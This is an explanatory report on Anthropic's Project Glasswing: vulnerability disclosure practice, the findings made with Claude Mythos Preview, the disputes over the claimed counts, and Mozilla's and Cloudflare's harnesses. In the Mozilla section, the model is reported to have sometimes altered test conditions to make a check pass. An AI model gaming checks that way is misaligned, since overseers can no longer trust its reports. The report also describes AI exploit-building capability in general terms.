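# Anthropic's first Project Glasswing report on vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview

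## How software flaws are found, reported and fixed

The AI company Anthropic runs Project Glasswing to help selected organisations find security flaws in software before attackers do. It gives them access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model withheld from general release. Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April 2026 and published its first report on 22 May. By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in widely used software. The report also includes figures from a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic warned in the report that the model was finding flaws faster than people could verify, disclose and patch them.

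Figures like these can combine flaws that a model has only suggested, flaws that an engineer has confirmed, and flaws that a project has already fixed. Interpreting the figures requires some knowledge of what normally happens to a flaw.

### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should prevent. Most bugs, such as a calendar showing the wrong week, don't give an attacker a way to do that.

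Many vulnerabilities are memory errors. Anthropic (2026) lists one on the public dashboard of its findings, in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. While reading a settings file, the program copied a value into a 32-byte space without checking the value's length. Anything longer overflowed into neighbouring memory and overwrote what was there. An overflow often just crashes the program, but an attacker who controls the extra bytes can sometimes overwrite the program's record of which instruction to run next, and so take over the program. Errors of the same kind can differ in severity. The dashboard lists the OpenSC overflow as low in severity and several overflows in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, as critical.

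Rocket.Chat, a chat server for workplaces, did not effectively check who was calling its command for deleting a message's file. Someone who had never logged in could therefore use the command to delete files of their choosing. The flaw involved no memory error, and the command worked as written.

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Researchers often send a harmless version, called a proof of concept, with their report so that the developers can see the problem for themselves. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), distinguishes such demonstrations from active exploitation, in which someone runs malicious code on a system without its owner's permission.

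### Severity, and why assessors disagree

Severity is a rating of the harm a vulnerability could do: low, medium, high or critical. Most assessors work it out with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which a non-profit called FIRST maintains. In version 3.1, the assessor chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Five describe the attack: where the attacker must be (for instance, anywhere on the network or at the machine itself), whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges the attacker needs, whether someone else must act, and whether the damage reaches beyond the faulty component. The other three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula turns the values into a score between 0.0 and 10.0. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classes scores up to 3.9 as low, from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as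 high and from 9.0 as critical.

Competent assessors can give the same flaw different CVSS scores because they make different assumptions about where the software runs and what an attacker could do with the flaw. Suppose an open-source library for decoding images has a memory error that a malformed image triggers. One assessor imagines a photo viewer on a laptop. The victim has to open the file, which CVSS treats as a local attack needing user interaction, and if the attacker can then take over the program, the score is 7.8 (high). A second assessor imagines a website that makes thumbnails of images uploaded by strangers. The attack then comes over the network and needs no user interaction, so the score is 9.8 (critical). A third also assumes the laptop photo viewer, but can produce only a crash and not a takeover, and gives the flaw 5.5 (medium). The code alone may not be enough to determine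 which assumptions are right.

In practice, assessors disagree on these same points. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent answers about the attacker's position, user interaction and the spread of damage, including for memory errors like the one in the picture library. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave severity ratings that differed from their own earlier ones. The ambiguity of the metrics contributed more to these inconsistencies than the assessors' experience did.

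*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 44,180 public records that each had two ratings, one from the NVD and one from the organisation that issued the record. For 194 of the 266 issuing organisations, the median record differed from the NVD's version on at least one of the eight metrics. The researchers then discussed examples with the NVD and several issuers. Some differences were human error, but in other cases the researchers concluded that it was right for the ratings to differ.

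A count of "high-severity" flaws means little unless readers know whose ratings it uses. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic may record three severity ratings for a single finding: one from Claude (the family of models that includes Mythos Preview), one from an outside security firm and one from the project itself. About three weeks after the public list of findings appeared, Garrity objected in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the list gave these ratings without the CVSS values behind them, so readers could not see why Claude's were higher.

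### From discovery to installed fix

Suppose two volunteers maintain a software library for handling images, and a phone manufacturer builds it into its gallery app. A model reads the library's code and produces an image that crashes it. At this point the flaw is only a candidate. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produces as a candidate, before anyone has looked at it.

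The next step is triage, in which someone reproduces the crash, decides whether it is a real vulnerability and rates its severity. A large software company has a product security team for this. In a volunteer project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) does it, often in their spare time. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to triage some of its findings before they are reported. It sends others to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for this. A finding that passes triage may still not lead to a fix, either because someone has already reported the same flaw or because the maintainers decide it falls outside the threats their project tries to guard against. Anthropic counts both kinds as true positives.

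The finder reports the flaw privately. In a company, the security team passes the report to the engineers responsible for the component, testers check the fix, and a release team ships it. In an open-source project, one volunteer may do all of this, though the finder can help by including a draft patch. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, the founders created it because they believe AI now finds vulnerabilities faster than the existing process can handle them.

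When the patch is ready, the volunteers release a new version and usually publish an advisory, a public notice of which versions have the flaw and which one fixes it. Each phone stays vulnerable until the manufacturer notices the release, builds it into the app, tests the result and sends out an update, and the owner installs it. Tim Willis of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, said in TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before* that for the end user a flaw is "only fixed when they download the update and install it". Anthropic counts a finding as "patched upstream" once the volunteers release the new version, whether or not the update has reached any phones.

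An attacker can use the flaw at almost any point in this sequence. Before it is reported, anyone else who finds it can exploit it without the developers knowing it exists. During the private period, it stays secret only as long as nobody rediscovers it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a case in which secrecy lasted only hours. Third parties independently found and published the same class of flaw before any distribution of the affected software had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

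Once released, a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero now assumes that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit, which it calls a reasonable though imperfect model.

Many systems are therefore most exposed during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming available and users installing it. This gap can be long even for flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, cited in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of such flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full repair was 43 days. Installing an update also generally does not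 remove an intruder who got in earlier, as CISA warned in a directive that ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* summarises.

### Coordinated disclosure and Anthropic's terms

Finders usually report flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish the details only after a fix or a deadline. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which alerts attackers as well as users, and telling only the maintainer with no deadline, which leaves the maintainer free to do nothing. From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and, if they met that deadline, allowed 30 more for users to install it.

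Anthropic had a similar policy when it published the May report. On 16 November 2026 it announced shorter periods, which apply only to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The table draws on Anthropic's current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Garrity's quotations from the earlier version, and the comparison in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

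| Term | Reports before 1 January 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication if no patch appears | 90 days after the report | 30 days if critical or high, otherwise 45 |
| Full technical details after a patch | about 45 days later | about 30 days later |
| Extension for a maintainer who is making progress | 14 days | 14 days |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Maintainer does not reply | outside coordinator after 30 days | outside coordinator after 15 days |

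Garrity, who was tracking whether Anthropic met its deadlines, thought the earlier policy contradicted itself. In one place, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch was released, whichever came first. In another, it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". The two statements are consistent if the first refers to a basic notice for defenders and the second to information an attacker would want, though the policy does not make that distinction explicit. On this reading, if Anthropic reported a flaw on 1 March and the maintainer patched it on 30 April, Anthropic could publish the notice that day and the full details around 14 June. Without a patch, it would publish on 30 May, or on 13 June with the extension.

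Anthropic may also move any deadline in extenuating circumstances. Under the current text, it may withhold technical details for longer when a patch is unusually hard to deploy, or release them early when they are already public. It generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. It also says it will not send a single project large numbers of findings before trying to agree on a pace with its maintainers. Nearly every clause states an aim rather than a commitment, so missing a date does not necessarily breach the policy.

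The policy covers flaws that Anthropic itself discovers. It sets no timetable for a Glasswing partner that finds a flaw in its own product.

Anthropic justified the shorter periods by saying that the old ones assumed repairs at human speed and little chance of someone else finding the same flaw, and that "neither assumption holds today". Shorter periods put the burden on whoever writes the patch. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins made that objection to Project Zero, which is shortening its own deadline in stages, and predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

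### Identifiers and the list of exploited flaws

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme gives publicly known flaws a common name, such as CVE-2026-40528 for the OpenSC overflow. CISA sponsors the programme and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it, but other organisations assign most of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues report that by mid-2025, 458 organisations in 40 countries were authorised to issue CVE identifiers, including software companies, open-source projects and research groups. An issuer can reserve a number while the flaw is still secret and fill in the record later. A GHSA identifier refers to a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code.

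The number of identifiers can differ from the number of flaws. One finding may have both a CVE and a GHSA, and Anthropic's dashboard lists a single finding in the FreeBSD operating system with two CVE numbers. Other flaws get no identifier at all. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some release the fix without one. A volunteer may prefer to spend the time on the next fix, or may regard the flaw as an ordinary bug. Users who install every update still get the fix, but those who wait for a security notice may never learn that they needed it.

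CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which dates from 2021, when the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it or tried to use it in a real attack, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. A published proof of concept is not enough. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, whereas the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 alone, according to ITPro. Known attacks therefore involve a small share of known flaws, although the catalogue omits attacks that nobody detects and attacks on flaws without a CVE number.

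US federal agencies must act on the catalogue. Since June 2026, a directive from CISA (2026) that replaced its older rules has based the deadline for a repair on four factors: whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the system faces the public internet, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA examined, about 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day rule and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

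## February to April 2026: the first scans and the launch of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's search of open-source software began with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 February 2026, the day of the model's release, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced that they had used it to find and validate more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source code. Some had gone unnoticed for decades.

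The researchers put the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with the latest version of each project and ordinary tools for analysing programs, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. They gave the model no instructions on using the tools and did not build a specialised harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides its work and checks its output.

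They concentrated on memory errors because these are fairly easy to confirm. The program crashes, or a checking tool flags the bad memory access. Not every crash is a serious vulnerability, so they had Claude criticise its own results, remove duplicates and rank what was left. Anthropic's security researchers then validated the first findings and wrote patches by hand, and outside researchers joined them as the number of findings grew.

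The announcement described three of the flaws. In Ghostscript, a program for handling PDF and PostScript files, Claude got nowhere by fuzzing or by reading the code. It then went through the project's history of changes, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that used the same function without that protection. In OpenSC it searched for strcat, a function in the C language that joins pieces of text without checking whether the result fits, and found several uses in a row. (This is a different flaw from the settings-file overflow on Anthropic's dashboard.)

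The third flaw was in CGIF, a GIF library whose code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. The compression method adds an extra marker when its table of patterns fills up, so certain images come out larger and overflow the space set aside for them. A fuzzer could run every line of CGIF and still miss this, because the overflow happens only after a very specific sequence of operations.

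### Doubts about the 500

Outsiders could check very little of this. In a Mastodon post, *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*, the reporter Dan Goodin asked whether anyone had confirmed that the flaws were new and of high severity. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont replied that the announcement lacked CVE numbers and links to the fixes. Another participant asked for the false-positive rate, since the model might have flagged 500 candidates or five million to find 500 real flaws.

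In Anthropic's announcement, an old Ghostscript fix was only the clue that led to a second flaw. One critic in the thread misread this and accused Anthropic of passing off the old fix as a discovery.

On 20 February, Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, tracked down what appeared to be the three fixes. None of the flaws seemed to have a CVE number. Anthropic had described all three as patched, but only CGIF had released its fix. Ghostscript and OpenSC had changed their source code but not yet issued new versions. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about how much the flaws mattered.

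Schwartz (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer, replied by quoting the description of strcat as "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs" from the explanation attached to OpenSC's change. Schwartz took this to mean OpenSC's developers thought the change was pointless and made it to stop the reports. The quotation suggests impatience with such reports, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could have triggered the overflow.

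The "high-severity" label came from Anthropic, not from the projects. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) repeated the figure on 20 February as "over 500 vulnerabilities", without a severity, and said that triage and disclosure were still under way. The ongoing triage is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that the researchers had validated every vulnerability, unless validation meant only confirming that each error was real.

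Others thought the sceptics had dismissed the claim too quickly. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quoted Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, who said that the researchers he talked to did not regard it as a joke. He thought finding flaws suited language models unusually well, because flaws follow known patterns and a model can test each guess and learn from the result. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, 14 of which Mozilla rated high. Mozilla's ratings show that the model could find flaws which the browser's own developer took seriously, though they don't confirm the 500.

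The blog post *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, an early response to the February announcement, warned that the reports could strain open-source maintainers even if every one were correct. It said that maintainers of many projects were already close to burnout, and that security patches are harder work than ordinary ones.

### The launch on 7 April

Anthropic began scanning open-source software with an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview before the end of February. It announced the model and Project Glasswing together on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Nine are technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation,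 a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan open-source software as well as their own.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model. After the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on open-source security, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised a public report within 90 days, by 6 July.

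Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of its skill at building exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with Opus 4.6 on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described the result as 181 usable attacks, but 181 is the number of successful attempts on the same set of flaws. The exploits ran in a test version of Firefox's JavaScript engine rather than the full browser.

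Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to also combine partial exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. The company attributed the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, so it expected other developers' models to acquire it before long. Anthropic restricted access to give defenders a head start while it worked on safeguards that could block dangerous outputs.

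### How the model searched

For the April findings, Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness that started the model in a container cut off from the internet, with a project's source code and a running copy of the program. They gave it a one-paragraph prompt that was essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging code where that helped. Finally, it either reported no bug or wrote a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the problem.

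The researchers ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting. A file of fixed values would get a 1, while a file that processed data from the internet would get a 5. Another copy of the model then read each finished report and judged whether the bug was real and important enough to pursue. Human reviewers checked the most severe findings before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

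### What Anthropic showed

Anthropic's launch page highlighted flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux. The flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. It involved how a computer tells a sender which ranges of data have arrived, so that the sender resends only the gaps. OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps and checked that the end of each reported range made sense, but not the start. If the start was far enough out of place, a numerical overflow made OpenBSD treat it as both before a gap and after all the data received so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to it, and crashed.

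Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way, though Anthropic did not claim they could take it over. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

The 16-year-old flaw was in FFmpeg, which much software uses to play and convert video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, 65,535 means that the part belongs to no slice. If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them has that number, and FFmpeg treats the empty space beside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. Carlini and colleagues did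 not rate the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

The Linux findings were more serious, but Anthropic published less about them. In nearly a dozen cases, the model had chained two to four vulnerabilities in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. For example, one flaw might reveal where the kernel keeps its data in memory, and another might let the attacker change that data. These attacks require existing access to the machine. The model also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them.

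Anthropic said on the launch page that maintainers had patched all three examples. The security firm VulnCheck wrote later in April that all three were still being kept secret until they were patched. That can't be right for OpenBSD and FFmpeg, since Anthropic had already published detailed explanations of both. The position on Linux was mixed, because Carlini and colleagues wrote that most of the exploits used flaws that were unpatched or only recently patched.

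A fourth example was stronger evidence of the model's abilities than the OpenBSD and FFmpeg examples. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server and wrote a working exploit for it, with no human help after the first request. The exploit gave someone who had never logged in complete control of the server. FreeBSD had published its advisory on 26 March, crediting Nicholas Carlini "using Claude". According to flyingpenguin's critical blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, the credit left unclear whether he had used Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, but Carlini later confirmed that it was Mythos Preview.

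### The claim of thousands

Anthropic's largest claim was that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and every major browser. Outsiders could not verify this in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and Anthropic kept the rest secret. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* pointed out that the model's 244-page system card, Anthropic's account of the model's abilities and risks, gave no count of the new flaws.

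The figure was partly an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the other findings held up equally well, there would be more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

The 198 reports may not have been typical, however, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to reviewers first. The agreement is also surprisingly close, since the CVSS users Wunder and colleagues surveyed often disagreed with their own earlier ratings. If the contractors could see Claude's ratings while they worked, those ratings may have influenced their own. The contractors were also judging severity for Anthropic, before most maintainers had given an opinion.

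Instead of details, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some reports and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different code. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Until then, readers cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so details of a flaw it reported on launch day could stay secret until 20 August.

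### VulnCheck's first count

In mid-April VulnCheck tried to measure the results from public records. It searched the whole CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' products that connect to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators: 28 in Firefox, nine in the encryption library wolfSSL, and one each in FreeBSD, OpenSSL and NGINX Plus. VulnCheck could tie only the FreeBSD flaw explicitly to Glasswing, and it relied on Anthropic's own account to do so because the CVE record credits only "Claude".

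CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) put this count in its headline on 16 April, nine days after the launch. The count of explicit links was accurate, but it was a poor guide to how many flaws the model had found. All 28 Firefox records predated the launch, and 22 appeared on 24 February, matching the number of flaws Opus 4.6 had found. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws were not counted because Anthropic had given no CVE numbers for them, although it had described both publicly.

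VulnCheck acknowledged another weakness in its method. Organisations that issue CVE records fill in the credits differently, and some leave people out. A Glasswing partner that found a flaw in its own product would have had little reason to credit Anthropic.

Timing mattered even more, because fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities had been patched. If Anthropic had found 5,000 by April, fewer than 50 would have been fixed, and only some of those would have had a public CVE record naming Anthropic. The public record could have looked much the same if Anthropic had found only 500. The low count was therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, though the secrecy behind it did not support the company's claims either. By 2 November, Anthropic counted 230 CVE records across its findings, including those from other Claude models.

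VulnCheck concluded that the impact publicly attributable to Glasswing "remains limited so far". It asked Anthropic to list its advisories and disclosures on a single page, and expected the report due in July to be the real test.

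## April and May 2026: how Mozilla and Cloudflare used the model

A language model asked to find a vulnerability can write a convincing description of one that doesn't exist, and an engineer may then spend hours finding out that it isn't real. To get useful results, someone has to decide where the model should look and make it prove what it reports. The fullest first-hand accounts of how to do this come from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, and Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites and other applications.

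### The first reports on Firefox

Anthropic's work on Firefox started as a test of its own models. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a set of exercises in reproducing known vulnerabilities, so Anthropic wanted a harder test. It gave Opus 4.6 old versions of Firefox and had it look for flaws that people had since found. The model reproduced a high percentage of them, but Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had seen some in its training data. Anthropic therefore had it search the current version for new flaws.

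Anthropic's researchers began with the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw before the company reported it, and by then the model had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla's engineers asked for all the findings in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security.

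In two weeks Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla judged that 22 of them described vulnerabilities and fixed those in Firefox 148, which it released on 24 February. The other 90 or so were ordinary bugs such as crashes and logic errors, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

Four in five reports therefore had no bearing on security, which would normally annoy a maintainer, but Mozilla welcomed them because they were quick to check. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* explains that the vulnerability reports included minimal test cases, which are short inputs that trigger the problem and contain little else. Mozilla's engineers began fixing the first bugs within hours. Some of the minor findings were the kind of bug that fuzzers also catch, but others were logic errors that fuzzers had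 never exposed.

### How Mozilla made the model prove its findings

Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read high-risk code and point out vulnerabilities. The results showed some promise but included too many false positives for Mozilla to use the method on a large scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the later improvement to more capable models and to harnesses that let a model run tests instead of only reading code.

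After fixing the February reports, Mozilla's engineers built a harness on top of their existing fuzzing systems. They first ran Opus 4.6 on a small scale, watching it work and adjusting the prompts. Then they ran many copies in parallel, each in a temporary virtual machine with one file to search. Engineers chose the files and functions, using automated signals to help. In the central instruction, they told the model that this part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case.

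That instruction would lead to false alarms if the model only had to describe a bug, but here it had to make Firefox fail. For memory errors, Mozilla used AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks a program's memory accesses as it runs and reports any that fall outside the proper bounds or touch memory the program has already released. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead described triggering AddressSanitizer as a clear success condition. If the model doesn't trigger it, the harness prompts the model to keep working.

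Grinstead had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total. In most of them, the model had changed a condition to make the test succeed, such as by switching on a setting meant for testing or using a private function. The failure was real, but an attacker could not have caused it in an ordinary copy of Firefox. Mozilla changed the harness after each such case.

The harness went on to find 271 of the vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, so 15 false positives would be about one in twenty. That rate excludes the guesses the model abandoned because it couldn't demonstrate them. Those guesses used computing time, but no engineer had to read them, which is the main benefit of requiring a demonstration.

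However, this kind of test detects only certain flaws. Grinstead called memory errors "especially easy to validate". The Rocket.Chat flaw, in which a server failed to check who was deleting a file, would not have triggered AddressSanitizer. A harness that relies on crashes will tend to find flaws that cause them, so a clean result is little evidence that the code is free of other flaws.

Mozilla also had to adapt the tests to Firefox's sandbox. Firefox runs each website's code in a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process usually needs a second flaw to reach the more privileged parent process. To search for second flaws, Mozilla assumed that the attacker already controlled the sandboxed process. It therefore let the model rewrite parts of Firefox's source code, provided the altered code ran only inside that process. The altered copies stayed in isolated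 virtual machines, which Mozilla destroyed after each analysis. According to Mozilla, fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding sandbox escapes, and the models covered this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but it published twelve of these reports early. One flaw was 20 years old and another 15. A third flaw involved a table so long that its row count did not fit in the space Firefox had set aside for it. The test case was extremely small, yet fuzzers had missed the problem for years.

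A fourth report shows that the model could sometimes reason about flaws that don't simply crash the program. A sandboxed process could send the parent process any image as browser wallpaper. This is harmless unless the parent's image decoder also has a flaw, in which case the image could provide a way out of the sandbox. To notice the problem, the model had to work out that the parent was trusting data from an untrustworthy source.

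The logs also show that the model tried many times to escape the sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. These attempts failed because Mozilla had frozen prototypes in the parent process by default. It had made that change after outside researchers escaped the sandbox the same way, instead of fixing each case separately.

### What the number 271 counts

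Mozilla was not among the eleven launch partners that Anthropic named, but it received an early version of Mythos Preview through its collaboration with Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified.

Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. These ratings depend mainly on what the victim has to do. Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity flaw. A moderate flaw would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to take unusual and complicated steps, and a low one is an annoyance such as a safe crash. Mozilla reserves "critical" for flaws that are already public or that attackers are already using, so the lack of critical ratings doesn't mean that these flaws were milder than critical ones.

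Mozilla rated the 180 flaws as high-severity by the standards it applies to other bugs. It gives that rating when it sees certain symptoms, such as a use-after-free, and assumes that any flaw with those symptoms could be exploitable with enough effort. It generally doesn't test that assumption, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more flaws, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has built an exploit. In most cases one high-severity flaw is not enough to compromise the browser.

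The public record seems to differ from the announcement. In its security advisory for Firefox 150, Mozilla (2026) originally listed 41 CVE numbers and later added two. Only three entries credit Anthropic's researchers "using Claude", and Mozilla rated only one of those high. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog also thought the advisory and the announcement looked rather different.

But those three flaws are not among the 271. Anthropic had sent them to Mozilla a couple of months earlier, and Mozilla gives outside reports their own CVE numbers. It groups the bugs it finds internally, and it counted the model's findings as internal because its own staff ran the harness. Three of the 41 original entries are such groups, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 exceeds 271 because the groups also include bugs that Mozilla found by fuzzing, by manual inspection or with other models.

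The three group entries credit Mozilla's engineers and its fuzzing team, and mention neither Anthropic nor Claude. A search of CVE records for the word "Anthropic", like the one VulnCheck ran a few days before the release, would have missed all 271 bugs. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* correctly explained that the two numbers measure different things, but then described the CVE count as a measure of how much AI-generated code ships, although the count has nothing to do with who wrote the code.

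Mozilla grouped the bugs by the Firefox versions that contained them. The group of 55 affects a long-term support version from 2023, so those bugs had probably been in the browser for almost three years or longer.

Firefox 150 was one of several releases in April, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month. Mozilla gave exact figures for the first and last rows of the table below and said the remaining 111 bugs divided roughly into thirds.

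| How people found the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mozilla's harness with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mozilla's harness with Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's harness with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

For comparison, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in each month of 2025, 61 in February 2026 and 76 in March, according to Willison's (2026) transcription of Mozilla's chart. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others tested fixes, sorted reports and managed the releases.

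### Cloudflare's first attempt

Mozilla was searching a single product that it knew well, while Cloudflare was searching more than fifty repositories (separate stores of code). These covered much of the software that runs Cloudflare's network, as well as open-source projects it depends on. Cloudflare described the work on 18 May in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026).

When Cloudflare began experimenting with AI models in 2025, it asked a general coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools.) The agent produced findings but examined very little of the code.

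Coding agents are good at tasks like building a feature, where they read a lot of code and pursue one idea at a time. A vulnerability researcher instead asks a narrow question, such as whether outside data can end up in a particular system command, and repeats this thousands of times for other parts of the code and other kinds of attack. A single agent is slow at this because it works through the questions in sequence. Its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, is also limited. When the window fills up, the agent condenses what it has read and may lose an early finding that would have mattered later. Cloudflare estimated that one session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what there is to examine.

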